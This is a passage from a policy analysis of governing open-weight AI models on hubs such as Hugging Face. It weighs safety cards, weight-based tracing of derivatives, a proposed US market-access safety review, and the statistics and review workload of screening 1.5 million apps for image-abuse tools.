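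Chae and colleagues propose a standard set of three documents:

- a safety card that names every model that shaped this one, including any that wrote its training data or graded its answers, and reports how it behaved in realistic attempts at misuse;
- a use policy in a standard format;
- a revised version of the Apache licence that makes the policy part of its terms and covers the model's outputs and data.

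They expect critics to say that disclosure costs money and that few people read it, as with privacy notices. They reply that most readers of model cards are developers, who know what to look for. That is fair for a company choosing a model, but less so for someone who picks an image model because of its sample pictures. They also address the objection that developers will describe their own models too favourably, answering that three documents that must agree are harder to fake and that outside audits could check them.

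Enforcement is the larger problem, because developers of open-weight models can rarely see who breaks the terms. It is also uncertain whether copyright, which open-source licences rely on, protects weights at all. Chae and colleagues want hubs to help by requiring users to acknowledge the terms before downloading, making well-documented models more visible, and removing models repeatedly linked to misuse.

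Someone who uploads an abliterated model for criminals will not fill in a safety card honestly. But a hub could refuse to publish a model until the uploader names its parent models, and then check the answer against the weights. A false answer would give staff a clear reason to act, regardless of how dangerous the model is. Answering would take honest uploaders a minute or two, at least for models with only one or two parents.

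### Safety review as a condition of market access

All of these measures rely on a developer or hub choosing to take part. MacCarthy instead wants US law to require every AI model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to meet the country's safety requirements as a condition of access to the American market. The present review is voluntary, and in August 2026 the administration told leading companies that it would not safety-test open-weight models, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026).

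MacCarthy thinks a ban on dangerous models would push them underground, where ordinary companies would not use them. Most people would need a hub to download a large model or a cloud company to run it, and US law can reach both. The usual objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on a file. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who argues that people share new weights around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy compares this argument to the claim that gun control disarms only the law-abiding, and points out that governments also ban child sexual abuse material although some people still obtain it.

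He is probably right about ordinary companies and casual users. His comparison is weaker for skilled attackers, because guns have to be made and smuggled one at a time, while a single leaked copy of a model can supply everyone. LLaMA spread early on through BitTorrent, without needing a hub or a cloud company. A ban would also deprive defenders of legal access to models that attackers could still find.

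MacCarthy accepts that offshore hosts are the main gap and wants to close it through cooperation with China. He argues that the US would have more leverage if Chinese developers had to pass a US review to reach American customers. That leverage would depend on how much those developers earn in the US. A company that gives its weights away and sells little in the US could ignore the review, though it might still care about its reputation.

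*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators are considering a similar approach. They want AI companies to have a legal duty of care and the government to be able to block unsafe models. By contrast, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour, or legal protection, for open weights. It warns that Chinese laboratories have become the world's default source of open weights. A review that mainly delayed American releases could strengthen that position.

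An anonymous uploader has no market access to lose, so the government could apply a review of this kind to derivatives only through the hub. If it banned a base model, Hugging Face would need something like the tracing tools to find the models derived from it.

### Screening 1.5 million apps

Reviewing models before release and tracing which models they were built from would still miss some harmful apps, because people can build them from ordinary parts. To find those, a hub would have to test the apps themselves. AI Forensics' prototype detector suggests that this is feasible for undressing tools, but nobody has published its error rate, so the following numbers are assumptions.

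Suppose 1% of the 1.5 million apps on Hugging Face can produce banned images, and that a detector flags 95% of these harmful apps and clears 95% of the harmless ones.

| | Can produce banned images | Cannot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14,250 | 74,250 | 88,500 |
| Cleared | 750 | 1,410,750 | 1,411,500 |
| Total | 15,000 | 1,485,000 | 1,500,000 |

The chance that a flagged app really can produce such images is

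14,250 / 88,500 ≈ 16%.

A detector that is right 95% of the time is wrong about five of every six apps it flags, because harmless apps outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. If Hugging Face automatically removed every flagged app, it would delete more than 74,000 harmless ones.

People would have to check the results. At ten minutes an app, 88,500 checks would take 14,750 hours, or a little over eight years of full-time work for one person. A large company can afford that, but the reviewers would mostly see false alarms and might start to dismiss real ones out of habit.

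The hub could cut the work by running a second, different test on whatever the first one flagged. It could also test only the apps most likely to be harmful. Suppose 30,000 of the apps edit or generate pictures of people, including 12,000 of the 15,000 harmful ones.

| Approach | Apps flagged | Truly harmful | Harmful apps missed | Working years of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test on every app | 88,500 | 16% | 750 | 8.4 |
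| Two tests on every app | 17,250 | 78% | about 1,460 | 1.6 |
| One test on 30,000 picture apps | 12,300 | 93% | 3,600 | 1.2 |

The second row assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Image classifiers often misclassify the same apps, so the real improvement would be smaller. The third row misses the most harmful apps but could still be the best place to start, particularly if the hub began with the most visited apps.

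Ten minutes may be enough to review an image app, because the reviewer can look at the test's output, but it isn't enough to confirm that a model is unusually good at hacking. At eight hours each, reviewing 88,500 flagged models would take about 400 working years. Automatic screening followed by human review is therefore realistic for undressing apps well before it is for dual-use coding models.

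Apps also change, so Hugging Face could repeat the test whenever an owner saves a new version, as it does with malware scans. It would also need random checks, because an app that sends its work to another company's computers can start using a different model without any change to its files.

### Cost, coverage, independence and small developers

| Proposal | Cost | Coverage | Independence | Effect on small developers |
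|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning for malicious code | Low per file, and outside companies share the work | All public uploads, but only harmful code | Several companies, which the hub selects | Little, apart from false alarms |
| Tiered release | High, for specialist tests and controlled access | Powerful new base models | Good if public institutes do the assessing | Heavy for anyone whose model is near a threshold |
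| Tracing from weights | Low | Derivatives that share weights with a known model | High, since anyone can repeat the comparison | Little, unless the match is wrong |
| Matching documents | Low for the hub, some work for every uploader | Uploaders who cooperate | Low, because uploaders describe their own models | Paperwork and unfamiliar legal terms |
| Market-access review | High | Models that reach the US through companies its law can reach | Depends on who the government appoints | Heavy unless weaker models are exempt |
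| Screening apps | Moderate computing, plus years of human review | Public apps that the detector can operate | High if outsiders can repeat the tests | False alarms could take hobbyists' work offline |

The cheap proposals cover many models but provide little evidence of how dangerous each one is, while the expensive ones produce good evidence about a few. Combining them would help, because a public institute could test the strongest base models with their refusals removed, and the hub could use tracing to find the derivatives to which the results probably apply. The institute would not depend on the hub for money or access, so Nvidia could not end the tests if it disliked a result, whereas it could end a contract with a scanning company.

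This combination would also spare most small developers from review. A student who fine-tunes a weak model to sort recipes would not need a check, but one who fine-tunes the strongest open coding model for an equally harmless purpose might have to wait for one. A delay of several weeks could matter more to her than to a large company. The hub could publish a deadline for these checks and let the model go online if the reviewers missed it, though for the most dangerous base models it might reasonably hold the model until the check is finished.
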